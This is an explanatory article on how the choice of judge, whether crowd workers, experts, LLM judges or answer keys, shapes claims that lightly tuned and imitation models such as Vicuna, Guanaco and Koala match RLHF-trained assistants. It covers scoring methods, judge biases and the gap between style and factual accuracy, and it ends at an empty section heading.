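# How the choice of judge decides whether lightly tuned models match RLHF models

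## The models being compared and the ways of judging them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Companies turn such programs into assistants like ChatGPT by training them further. For several years the usual last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to adjust what the model writes. RLHF takes a lot of labour, and since 2023 several research groups have claimed that a model does about as well without it, after training on a small set of good example answers or with only a carefully written prompt. Other researchers dispute this. Much of the dispute depends on who or what judged the answers: paid members of the public, specialists, another language model, or a test with known answers.

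### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with a list of further questions instead of an answer.

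Two further stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model trains on example prompts paired with the desired answers. In preference optimisation it trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and RLHF is the best-known way of doing that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI, starting from the base model GPT-3 and a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and these served for SFT. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons each time. From the rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a number *r*, such that

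$$P(\text{labeler prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

In the last step, the SFT model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifted the model towards answers with high scores. A penalty for drifting from the original SFT model limited how much the trained model could exploit quirks of the reward model.

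Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is related to RLHF but takes less compute. It trains the model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The pairs need not come from people. For some of their pairs, Ettinger and colleagues used a large model's answer as the better one and a very small model's answer as the worse.

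A lightly tuned model is a base model that has had a small or cheap round of SFT and no preference optimisation. The smallest training set in the comparisons below has 1,000 examples, whereas Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Even that is modest by later standards. The Olmo 3 assistant that answers without a long reasoning trace was trained on about 2.15 million prompts for SFT and 260,000 for DPO. Besides using less data, light tuning leaves out the feedback that preference optimisation gives a model on which of its own attempts were worse, since SFT only gives it good answers to copy. How much this matters depends partly on whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is true. This is the claim that nearly all knowledge and ability comes from pretraining and that alignment training mainly teaches format and style.

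Imitation models, which are fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger model such as ChatGPT, complicate the comparison. Even if they are not trained with preference optimisation themselves, they can gain some of the effect of RLHF indirectly, because the answers they copy come from a model that was.

The "full pipeline" has also changed since the first of these claims. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that begins with SFT on 9.01 million examples, followed by six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and then RLHF. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. So matching an RLHF model from 2023 is a different test from matching a 2026 assistant that was also trained on tasks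 whose answers a program can check.

### Four kinds of judge

Crowd workers are people hired online, usually without special knowledge of the subject, to rate answers or pick the better one. They quickly notice whether an answer is clear, polite and on topic. Checking whether a date is right or a program runs takes more effort, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) point out in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators look for shortcuts. Their crowd workers missed factual errors that a more careful reading found, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. Crowd workers also have to guess what the writer of the prompt wanted. Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public website, don't have to guess, because they write the question themselves before voting for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

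Human judgments are slow to collect and more expensive than automatic ones. In 2023, *AlpacaFarm*, a system that simulates human feedback with language models, reported that simulated feedback cost one forty-fifth as much as feedback from crowd workers. Human judgments are also noisy. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so no judge, human or machine, can agree with all of them on every comparison.

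Experts can catch errors that crowd workers miss, but only in their own field and with enough time. Expertise and time are both expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking LLM judges against people, cites rates of up to 500 dollars an hour for an oncologist, with some tasks taking several hours. Expert studies therefore tend to cover few prompts, and experts also disagree with each other. Papers also use the word "expert" loosely. The 58 "expert-level" labelers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), were mostly graduate students judging questions on topics from roleplay to mathematics. Hosking and colleagues measured their crowd workers against experts who were the three researchers themselves.

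An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the same job. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three set-ups: the judge compares two answers, scores one answer alone, or scores one answer against a reference solution. LLM judges are attractive because they are cheap. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that a judgment cost about 0.1 to 1.5 US cents depending on the model, or roughly one to twelve dollars for a benchmark of 800 prompts. An LLM judge also reads every word of a long answer and can explain its choice. However, it has no independent source of truth unless someone supplies a reference or a search tool, and the answers it is judging can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 accept wrong solutions to elementary mathematics problems that it solved correctly when asked separately.

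LLM judges also have systematic leanings:

- Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second).
- Length bias is a preference for longer answers whatever their quality.
- Style bias rewards tone, structure and formatting over correctness.
- Self-preference favours the judge's own outputs, or outputs like them.

Judges' biases vary between models and have changed over the years. Position bias was serious in 2023 but close to nil in the five more recent models that Soumik tested, while most of those models strongly favoured an answer with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose. A judge's behaviour also depends on how its instructions are worded, so two papers that both report "GPT-4 as judge" may have used judges that behave differently. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions that anyone using an LLM judge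 should answer in print, including the exact model version, the date of access, the prompt structure and how the final score is produced.

The fourth kind of judge is an answer key. A program compares the model's final answer with the known correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This costs almost nothing beyond the computing, and anyone can repeat it. Charming wording doesn't affect the score, but the score also doesn't measure clarity, tact or the usefulness of an explanation. Answer keys exist only for questions with a definite answer, which excludes most of what people ask an assistant to write. Their scores can also be misleading for tuned models. A model may give the right answer in a form the checking program cannot read, so a little SFT can raise the score by teaching format alone. The test questions may also have leaked into the training data. Chang and colleagues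 removed 4,187 training examples for possible overlap with their benchmarks and still could not rule out leakage.

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer. A crowd worker or LLM judge picking the better of two answers therefore measures something close to what RLHF trains for. An answer key measures whether answers are correct, which RLHF may or may not improve.

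### Turning judgments into numbers

In most of the comparisons, the judge sees a prompt and two answers, one from the candidate model and one from a fixed opponent model, and declares a win, a loss or a tie for the candidate. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate. The win-or-tie rate also includes ties. Some authors instead count each tie as half a win, and others drop ties.

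In an invented example, a judge compares a lightly tuned model with an RLHF model on 100 prompts, and the lightly tuned model gets 30 wins, 25 ties and 45 losses.

| Way of counting | Lightly tuned model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 30% | 45% |
| Win-or-tie rate | 55% | 70% |
| Ties as half a win | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Ties left out | 40% | 60% |

A lightly tuned model can win or tie more than half of its comparisons with an RLHF model and still clearly lose overall. For example, if a judge prefers the lightly tuned model in 30% of cases, prefers the RLHF model in 45%, and calls the other 25% ties, a paper could accurately report that the lightly tuned model won 30% of the time, that its answers were as good or better in 55% of cases, or that it lost more often than it won. The 55% figure suggests parity, but by the same measure the RLHF model scores 70%.

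Ties can also mislead because judges record more of them when they can't tell the answers apart or haven't looked carefully. Each tie that replaces a clear verdict raises the win-or-tie rate of the model that would have lost and leaves the other model's rate unchanged. Studies that use LLM judges often add ties in the same way when they guard against position bias, because they show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its choice changes. Chatbot Arena separates "tie" from "both are bad", but many studies do not.

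Small samples are another problem. In the example, only 75 prompts produced a winner, and they split 60% to 40%. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that a study needs 153 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 split, and 617 for a 55–45 split. A small study that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a real one.

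The other common format scores each answer on its own, often from 1 to 10, and averages the scores. This avoids the need for pairs, but small differences get lost and the scale can shift when the judge changes. Ratios of these scores can also mislead. Suppose the opponent gets a 9 on every prompt and the candidate gets an 8. The candidate has 89% of the opponent's score but a win rate of zero, because it scored lower on every prompt.

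When many models meet in many pairings, researchers condense the results into one rating per model. Elo ratings, which come from chess, do this with the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal Elo ratings have even chances of winning, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. If ties count as half a win, the invented result above corresponds to a gap of about 53 points. Classical Elo updates the ratings after each match, so the final ratings depend on the order of the matches. The Bradley-Terry method instead fits all the results at once, using a formula of the same form. The reward model in RLHF also uses a formula of this form. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that the platform moved from Elo to Bradley-Terry because Bradley-Terry gives better statistical estimates.

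Such ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. But LLM judges sometimes prefer C to A, as *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents.

### The opponent, the prompts and the base model

Those loops are one reason the choice of opponent matters, since two candidates can each tie with the same third model and still be unequal when compared directly. The opponent's strength matters too, because if it wins nearly every time, both candidates score close to zero and the difference between them disappears. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of opponent affects a ranking about as much as the choice of judge, and they recommend using one from the middle of the ranking. The claim that a model "matches RLHF models" also means little unless it specifies which RLHF model, since some are much easier to match than others.

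The choice of prompts can unintentionally favour one model. Ouyang and colleagues drew their main test prompts from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, realised that this probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The mix of tasks can also skew a comparison. Most competent models will look alike to most judges on requests for travel tips, but a set heavy in mathematics or programming leaves more room for one model to be plainly wrong.

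The hardest confound to remove is the base model. If a lightly tuned model started from a larger or better pretrained base than the RLHF model, a draw between them doesn't show that the two kinds of tuning are equally effective, because good pretraining may have made up for poor tuning. A cleaner comparison starts from one base model and varies only the later training. Chang and colleagues could partly do this, because two of the three rival models they tested were built on the same base as theirs. Even with a shared base, the RLHF model has usually had far more SFT as well, so any lead it has may not come from preference optimisation. Separating the effects of SFT and preference optimisation requires scores for the same model before and after each stage.

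Few published comparisons control all of this, but many use more than one judge or were followed by a study in which a different judge evaluated the same models. For each comparison, the question is therefore only whether the verdict on the same models changes when the judge changes.

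## Vicuna and Guanaco: small chatbots scored by GPT-4 against ChatGPT

In March 2023 researchers from several universities released Vicuna-13B, a small chatbot that they said reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In May another group reported 99.3% for its chatbot, Guanaco. Both groups used GPT-4 as the judge, on the same 80 questions. Vicuna cost about 300 dollars to train, and Guanaco took a day on a single graphics processor. It seemed that a small team could nearly match a product that OpenAI had built with RLHF.

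### Two cheap models

The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Training on ChatGPT's responses makes Vicuna an imitation model.

In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) built Guanaco to demonstrate a way of fine-tuning large models with little memory. Their method stores the base model's weights at 4 bits each and trains only a small set of added weights. This cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on about 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. Where the collection held several replies to the same message, they kept only the one people had ranked highest. Although this used human preferences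 to select examples, the training was plain SFT, so Guanaco is a lightly tuned model. It is not an imitation model, because OpenAssistant's rules forbade contributors to use GPT models.

### How the percentage works

The Vicuna team had GPT-4 write the questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, estimation, coding and mathematics. For every question, GPT-4 then received the answers of two chatbots in one prompt and gave each a score out of 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The team added up each chatbot's 80 scores and divided one sum by the other:

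$$\frac{\text{Vicuna's total}}{\text{ChatGPT's total}}=\frac{638}{693}\approx 92\%$$

That is an average of 8.0 per question for Vicuna against 8.7 for ChatGPT. The ratio doesn't show where the missing points went. In an invented test of ten questions, two candidates get the same percentage in very different ways:

| | Opponent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight everyday questions | 9 each | 8 each | 9 each |
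| Two mathematics questions | 9 and 9 | 8 and 9 | 4 and 5 |
| Total | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Percentage of opponent's total | – | 90% | 90% |
| Win-or-tie rate | – | 10% | 80% |

A chatbot could be slightly worse than its opponent at almost everything, or it could match the opponent on everyday requests and fail at mathematics. Zheng and colleagues later found that Vicuna seemed closer to the second case. On their questions, its average win rate against other models was close to that of GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) in the humanities, at 47.5% compared with 53.8%, but far lower in mathematics, at 18.0% compared with 63.8%.

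The percentage also depends on how much of the scale the judge uses. A ratio has a clear meaning only if zero points stands for no quality, yet even the weakest chatbot in the Vicuna test, an untuned LLaMA-13B, averaged 6.4. It scored 74% of Vicuna's total, and Alpaca-13B, an earlier imitation model from Stanford, scored 83%. But GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to each of them on more than 90% of the questions, so two chatbots can differ widely in quality even when one scores 92% of the other's total. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna's as good or better on the other 45%.

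Vicuna's own total also changed, from 638 when paired with ChatGPT to 704 when paired with Alpaca, on the same 80 questions. GPT-4 evidently scored each answer partly by comparing it with the other. The Vicuna team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

Dettmers and colleagues repeated the procedure for Guanaco but ran every comparison in both orders, because they had noticed that GPT-4 gave a higher score to whichever answer came first. The largest Guanaco got 96.7% of ChatGPT's score when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when its own did. The published 99.3% is the average of the two, with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.4 points, so the data are about equally consistent with Guanaco scoring slightly below ChatGPT or slightly above it.

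One comparison in their results comes close to isolating RLHF. The OpenAssistant project had used RLHF to train the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA on the same conversations as Guanaco. Its model scored 94.9%, and the Guanaco of the same size scored 97.8%. However, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the OpenAssistant model's published scores match Vicuna-13B's in every column, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

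### Human raters on the same questions

Dettmers and colleagues found it unclear what an 8 out of 10 means across different tasks, so they recommended comparing answers in pairs instead. They had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare each pair of chatbot answers to the Vicuna questions, used GPT-4 to make the same comparisons, and converted the results into Elo ratings. They also used GPT-4 to judge answers to 953 user messages from a part of the OpenAssistant collection set aside for testing.

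| Model | Crowd workers, Vicuna questions | GPT-4, Vicuna questions | GPT-4, OpenAssistant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Bard | 909 | 902 | – |

The crowd workers rated the small chatbots more favorably than GPT-4 did. They ranked ChatGPT seventh out of eight, below Vicuna and every size of Guanaco. On these questions, the claim of parity looks stronger with human judges than with an LLM judge.

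The largest disagreement was over Guanaco-7B, which the crowd workers ranked third and GPT-4 ranked last. GPT-4's ranking may have been more accurate. Guanaco-7B scored much lower than the larger Guanaco models on a knowledge test (36.6%, against 62.2% for Guanaco-65B), and crowd workers often miss errors in confident answers. This is a guess, though, because Dettmers and colleagues did not check the chatbots' answers for factual accuracy.

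They summarised the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and subtracts the share that the judges order differently from the share that they order the same way, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The reported tau is 0.43, and the Spearman correlation, which uses the differences in rank, is 0.55. Dettmers and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from a single model: the eight models in the table form 28 pairs, the judges order six of those differently, and Guanaco-7B is in five of the six. (The ranks in the table give a tau of 0.57, somewhat higher than the reported figure.)

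GPT-4 and the crowd workers agreed less on individual questions. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement, was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the majority of the crowd workers, and only 0.42 among the crowd workers themselves. The researchers also disagreed with each other about many of the answers when they compared ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B by hand.

*PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) reused these crowd verdicts and compared Vicuna with GPT-3.5 separately. People rated Vicuna higher, by 920 Elo points to 868, while a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5 marginally higher, by 890 to 883. In direct comparisons of the two models, GPT-4's verdict matched the human majority only 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing between win, loss and tie would.

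The choice of questions also affected the result. When GPT-4 rated answers to the Vicuna questions, Guanaco-65B had an expected score of 58% against ChatGPT, and Vicuna had 51%. On the OpenAssistant questions, these scores fell to 49% and 39%, and ChatGPT moved up to second place. If anything, the OpenAssistant questions should have suited Guanaco, whose training data came from the same collection. Dettmers and colleagues suggest that Vicuna may have done worse on them because they are in several languages and it had trained only on English.

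The models rank differently again when they are scored against an answer key. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. LLaMA-65B scored 63.4% on it before tuning and 62.2% as Guanaco, so the tuning that brought Guanaco level with ChatGPT in GPT-4's scores did not raise its MMLU score. Dettmers and colleagues also tuned LLaMA-65B on FLAN v2, a large compilation of existing language tasks. That version had the best MMLU score of all, 63.9%, but on the Vicuna questions GPT-4 gave it only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score, the lowest result for any model of that size.

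### Testing the judge

Members of the Vicuna team later joined other researchers to study LLM judges more carefully (Zheng et al.). They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up, and used it to look for systematic errors in the judges' decisions.

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers would be about equally good, and showed both to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer that came first. When they asked GPT-4 for two scores instead of a verdict, its consistency fell to 51%. The percentages for Vicuna and Guanaco both came from prompts that asked for two scores.

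The bias nearly vanished when one model was much better than the other. GPT-4 was consistent in 99% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and untuned LLaMA-13B, but in only 74% of those between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. It was also more consistent on mathematics and coding (86% each) than on writing (42%) and the humanities (36%). Answer order therefore matters most for claims that two chatbots are nearly equal, especially on open-ended questions.

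To test for verbosity bias, also called length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the original ones, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. This is a fairly easy test because the padding is pure repetition. It does not show how GPT-4 treats longer answers that add some real detail, a problem that the benchmark AlpacaEval later addressed by correcting for length.

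Despite these faults, Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. On the first question of each conversation, agreement was 85% between GPT-4 and the human graders and 81% between two humans. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. When ties are included and the inconsistent verdicts are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

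Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the models, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The test included both GPT-4 and untuned LLaMA-13B, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. The 85% figure is good evidence that GPT-4 can tell a strong chatbot from a weak one, but it overstates how reliably GPT-4 can compare Vicuna with ChatGPT.

### Three thousand conversations and a knowledge test

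Zheng and colleagues also compared several versions of LLaMA on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored each answer on its own out of 10. These included two versions of Vicuna-7B, one trained on 3,000 selected conversations and the other on the full set of 125,000.

| Model | Fine-tuning text | MT-Bench score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 2.74 | 35.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million tokens | 4.54 | 40.1% |
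| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million tokens | 5.95 | 37.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 6.00 | 47.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 7.94 | 70.0% |

Training on the small set of 3,000 conversations closed 62% of the gap between LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, but only 6% on MMLU. The full set, with 77 times as much text, added only another 0.05 points on MT-Bench but almost 10 percentage points on MMLU. Anyone choosing training data by GPT-4's scores alone would have seen little reason to use more than 3,000 conversations.

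Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that a small, high-quality set can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the MMLU gain from the full set fits it less well, unless the extra training mostly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

However, Zheng and colleagues picked the 3,000 conversations from those that contained at least three turns written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore judging a model that had learned to imitate it, so some of the gain on MT-Bench could be due to self-preference.

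### When the judge and the training data are related

If an LLM judge favours its own way of writing, an imitation model can earn points just for resembling it. Zheng and colleagues found only mixed evidence of this. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Similarly, in the QLoRA ratings, GPT-4's expected score against an opponent rated 1000 is 88% when GPT-4 judges and 73% when crowd workers do. That gap could reflect bias, but a more careful judge might also rate the best model higher than crowd workers do.

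It is unclear whether self-preference by GPT-4 would help Vicuna or ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is as closely related to GPT-4 as Vicuna's training data is. GPT-4 rated Vicuna 10 Elo points lower than the crowd workers did and ChatGPT 50 points higher, so if GPT-4 favoured either model, it favoured ChatGPT.

A later, more controlled study, *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. It fine-tuned copies of one base model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these "students" against each other. The study's score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that student gets from the two judges involved. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives it 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%, because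 62 is 24% more than 50.

With Mistral-7B as the base model, the measured score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so the effect depends on the pair. The effect was also weaker when the judges were less similar to the models that supplied the training data. The score fell to 8.9% with GPT-4-turbo and a larger Gemini 1.5 as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0. The effect may also have been small for the original Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers and judged by GPT-4, a model from a different generation. The Vicuna trained on 3,000 conversations learned from GPT-4 itself, so Li and colleagues' results suggest a larger effect for that model.

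The score also depended on the training method. SFT on a model's answers produced the score of 23.6%, while DPO on its preferences produced 5.2%. Showing the base model four of the answers as examples in the prompt produced −2.7%. Developers make imitation models by SFT on another model's outputs, so imitation models are the most likely to benefit when a related model judges them. Much of the benefit seems to come from style. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measured self-preference against the verdicts of three neutral models, also found that answer style and the judge's post-training data influence it.

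Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of what researchers have called self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that answered a question badly is also likely to judge other answers to it badly, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. They took questions on which the judge's answer was the worse one, replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model, and counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured effect remained. GPT-4, tested on news summaries, was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. Some larger open models still clearly favoured their own answers, such as Llama-3.3-70B, by 23 percentage points on MMLU questions.

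This control may be too strict for imitation models. The 16 models in the study included several from the same families, so some of the substitute answers probably came from models in the judge's own family. The control would then cancel out any preference for that family's style.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family. Models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. For each family, the study compared the support its answers got from the judge in that family with the average support from the other three judges. All the judges saw the same answers, so good answers alone could not make a family look biased. Judges from every family favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and controlling for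 human verdicts on quality did not reduce the effect. Controlling for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced it by 61%, so familiar wording may explain much of the effect, although the experiment can't establish the cause.

Answer order was a bigger problem for these judges. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, more often than coin tosses would have. The newer models that Soumik tested had almost no position bias, but these judges date from 2024 and developers can still use them. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the direct effect of position but can also hide some of the family preference. Even so, the average family preference of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

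## Imitations of ChatGPT: rated highly by people, weak on facts

Human judges, like GPT-4, rated small imitation models close to ChatGPT. In April 2023, shortly after Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality for their model, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, described in *Koala* how they had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on dialogue data from the web, including many conversations with ChatGPT. The training took six hours and cost less than 100 dollars. In a blind comparison, crowd workers judged Koala's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's in more than half of the cases. The developers suggested that choosing training data carefully might improve open models more than making them bigger.

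Within weeks, largely the same group reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a series of imitation models and evaluated them using both human raters and tests with answer keys. Crowd workers again rated the best of the models close to ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, the models did no better than the base models they started from.

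### How the study worked

Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion as base models. Their main training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. They trained the models with plain SFT on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, which let them compare the benefit of more imitation data with that of a larger base model.

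Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, choosing the better answer or calling the two equal, and the majority decided. GPT-4 then judged answers to the same prompts.

The researchers left out prompts that involved code or were not in English because crowd workers could not review the answers reliably. That was sensible, but it excluded much of what people use chatbots for. Of 50 ShareGPT queries the researchers checked by hand, 16% were about coding and another 14% were not in English.

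The answer keys came from four benchmarks. MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test on which Guanaco did no better than its base model. Natural Questions contains short factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, HumanEval consists of small programming tasks graded by running the code against tests, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems.

### Where the judges disagreed

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The published charts do not separate wins from ties. ChatGPT's answer was rated better in the other 30%, so the imitation model won more often than it lost if fewer than 40% of the verdicts were ties. GPT-4 was more favourable to ChatGPT, rating roughly half or less of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

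The benchmark results were much worse. Training on the broad set of ChatGPT conversations did not raise the score on any of the four benchmarks and lowered it on some. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The ratings and the benchmarks agreed on some points but differed on how far the imitation models still were from ChatGPT. Ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 rose with the size of the base model but stopped rising early as the amount of imitation data grew. Benchmark scores also rose with model size and hardly changed with more data. The crowd workers were also right that tuning had improved the models, since untuned LLaMA often ignores an instruction and the imitation models stayed on task.

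Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. LLaMA-13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, nearly 7,000 times as many as the largest imitation set contained, so the imitation set probably added little general knowledge.

### Style without accuracy

To find out why people liked the imitation models so much, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. For comparison, they had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time, which gives a rough upper limit on how similar two answers can be.

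| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
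| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Trained on 150 million tokens, the imitation model matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as ChatGPT matched itself. Twenty million tokens were enough for it to match ChatGPT's authoritative tone completely.

In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model were both asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. These methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and so makes learning less noisy. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the researchers judged it completely inaccurate. For example, the answer wrongly described standard REINFORCE, which has no critic, as having a separate one for each action.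 A reader who doesn't know the subject would have little reason to prefer one answer to the other.

The developers of Koala had already suspected that small models pick up a confident style before they become equally accurate. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) describes how the style itself can cause errors. A model that has learned to write long, detailed answers makes up details to fill them when its knowledge runs out. In the paper's examples, a model starts with a correct answer and then adds false details, sometimes borrowed from similar items in the training data. A model trained on shortened answers wrote briefly and made fewer such errors.

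The style table doesn't prove that tone and layout caused the crowd workers' verdicts. Hosking and colleagues came closer to showing this by instructing models to answer either assertively or cautiously and hiding the instruction from the raters. Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, although answers may have seemed more assertive because they were better. In a separate analysis, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did.

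The argument that style fooled the crowd workers in the Berkeley study also has a gap, because Gudibande and colleagues did not have experts check the answers to the 255 prompts. They inferred from low scores on other questions, and from examples like the one about REINFORCE, that the raters had missed errors. But many of the 255 prompts may have needed little knowledge, so the answers really were about equally good. Both explanations could be partly true, and having experts regrade the same answers would show how much each contributes.

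One clear benefit of copying ChatGPT's manner was lower toxicity. On a test designed to elicit toxic text, the imitation models produced less of it as they trained on more data, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does.

### Broad and targeted imitation

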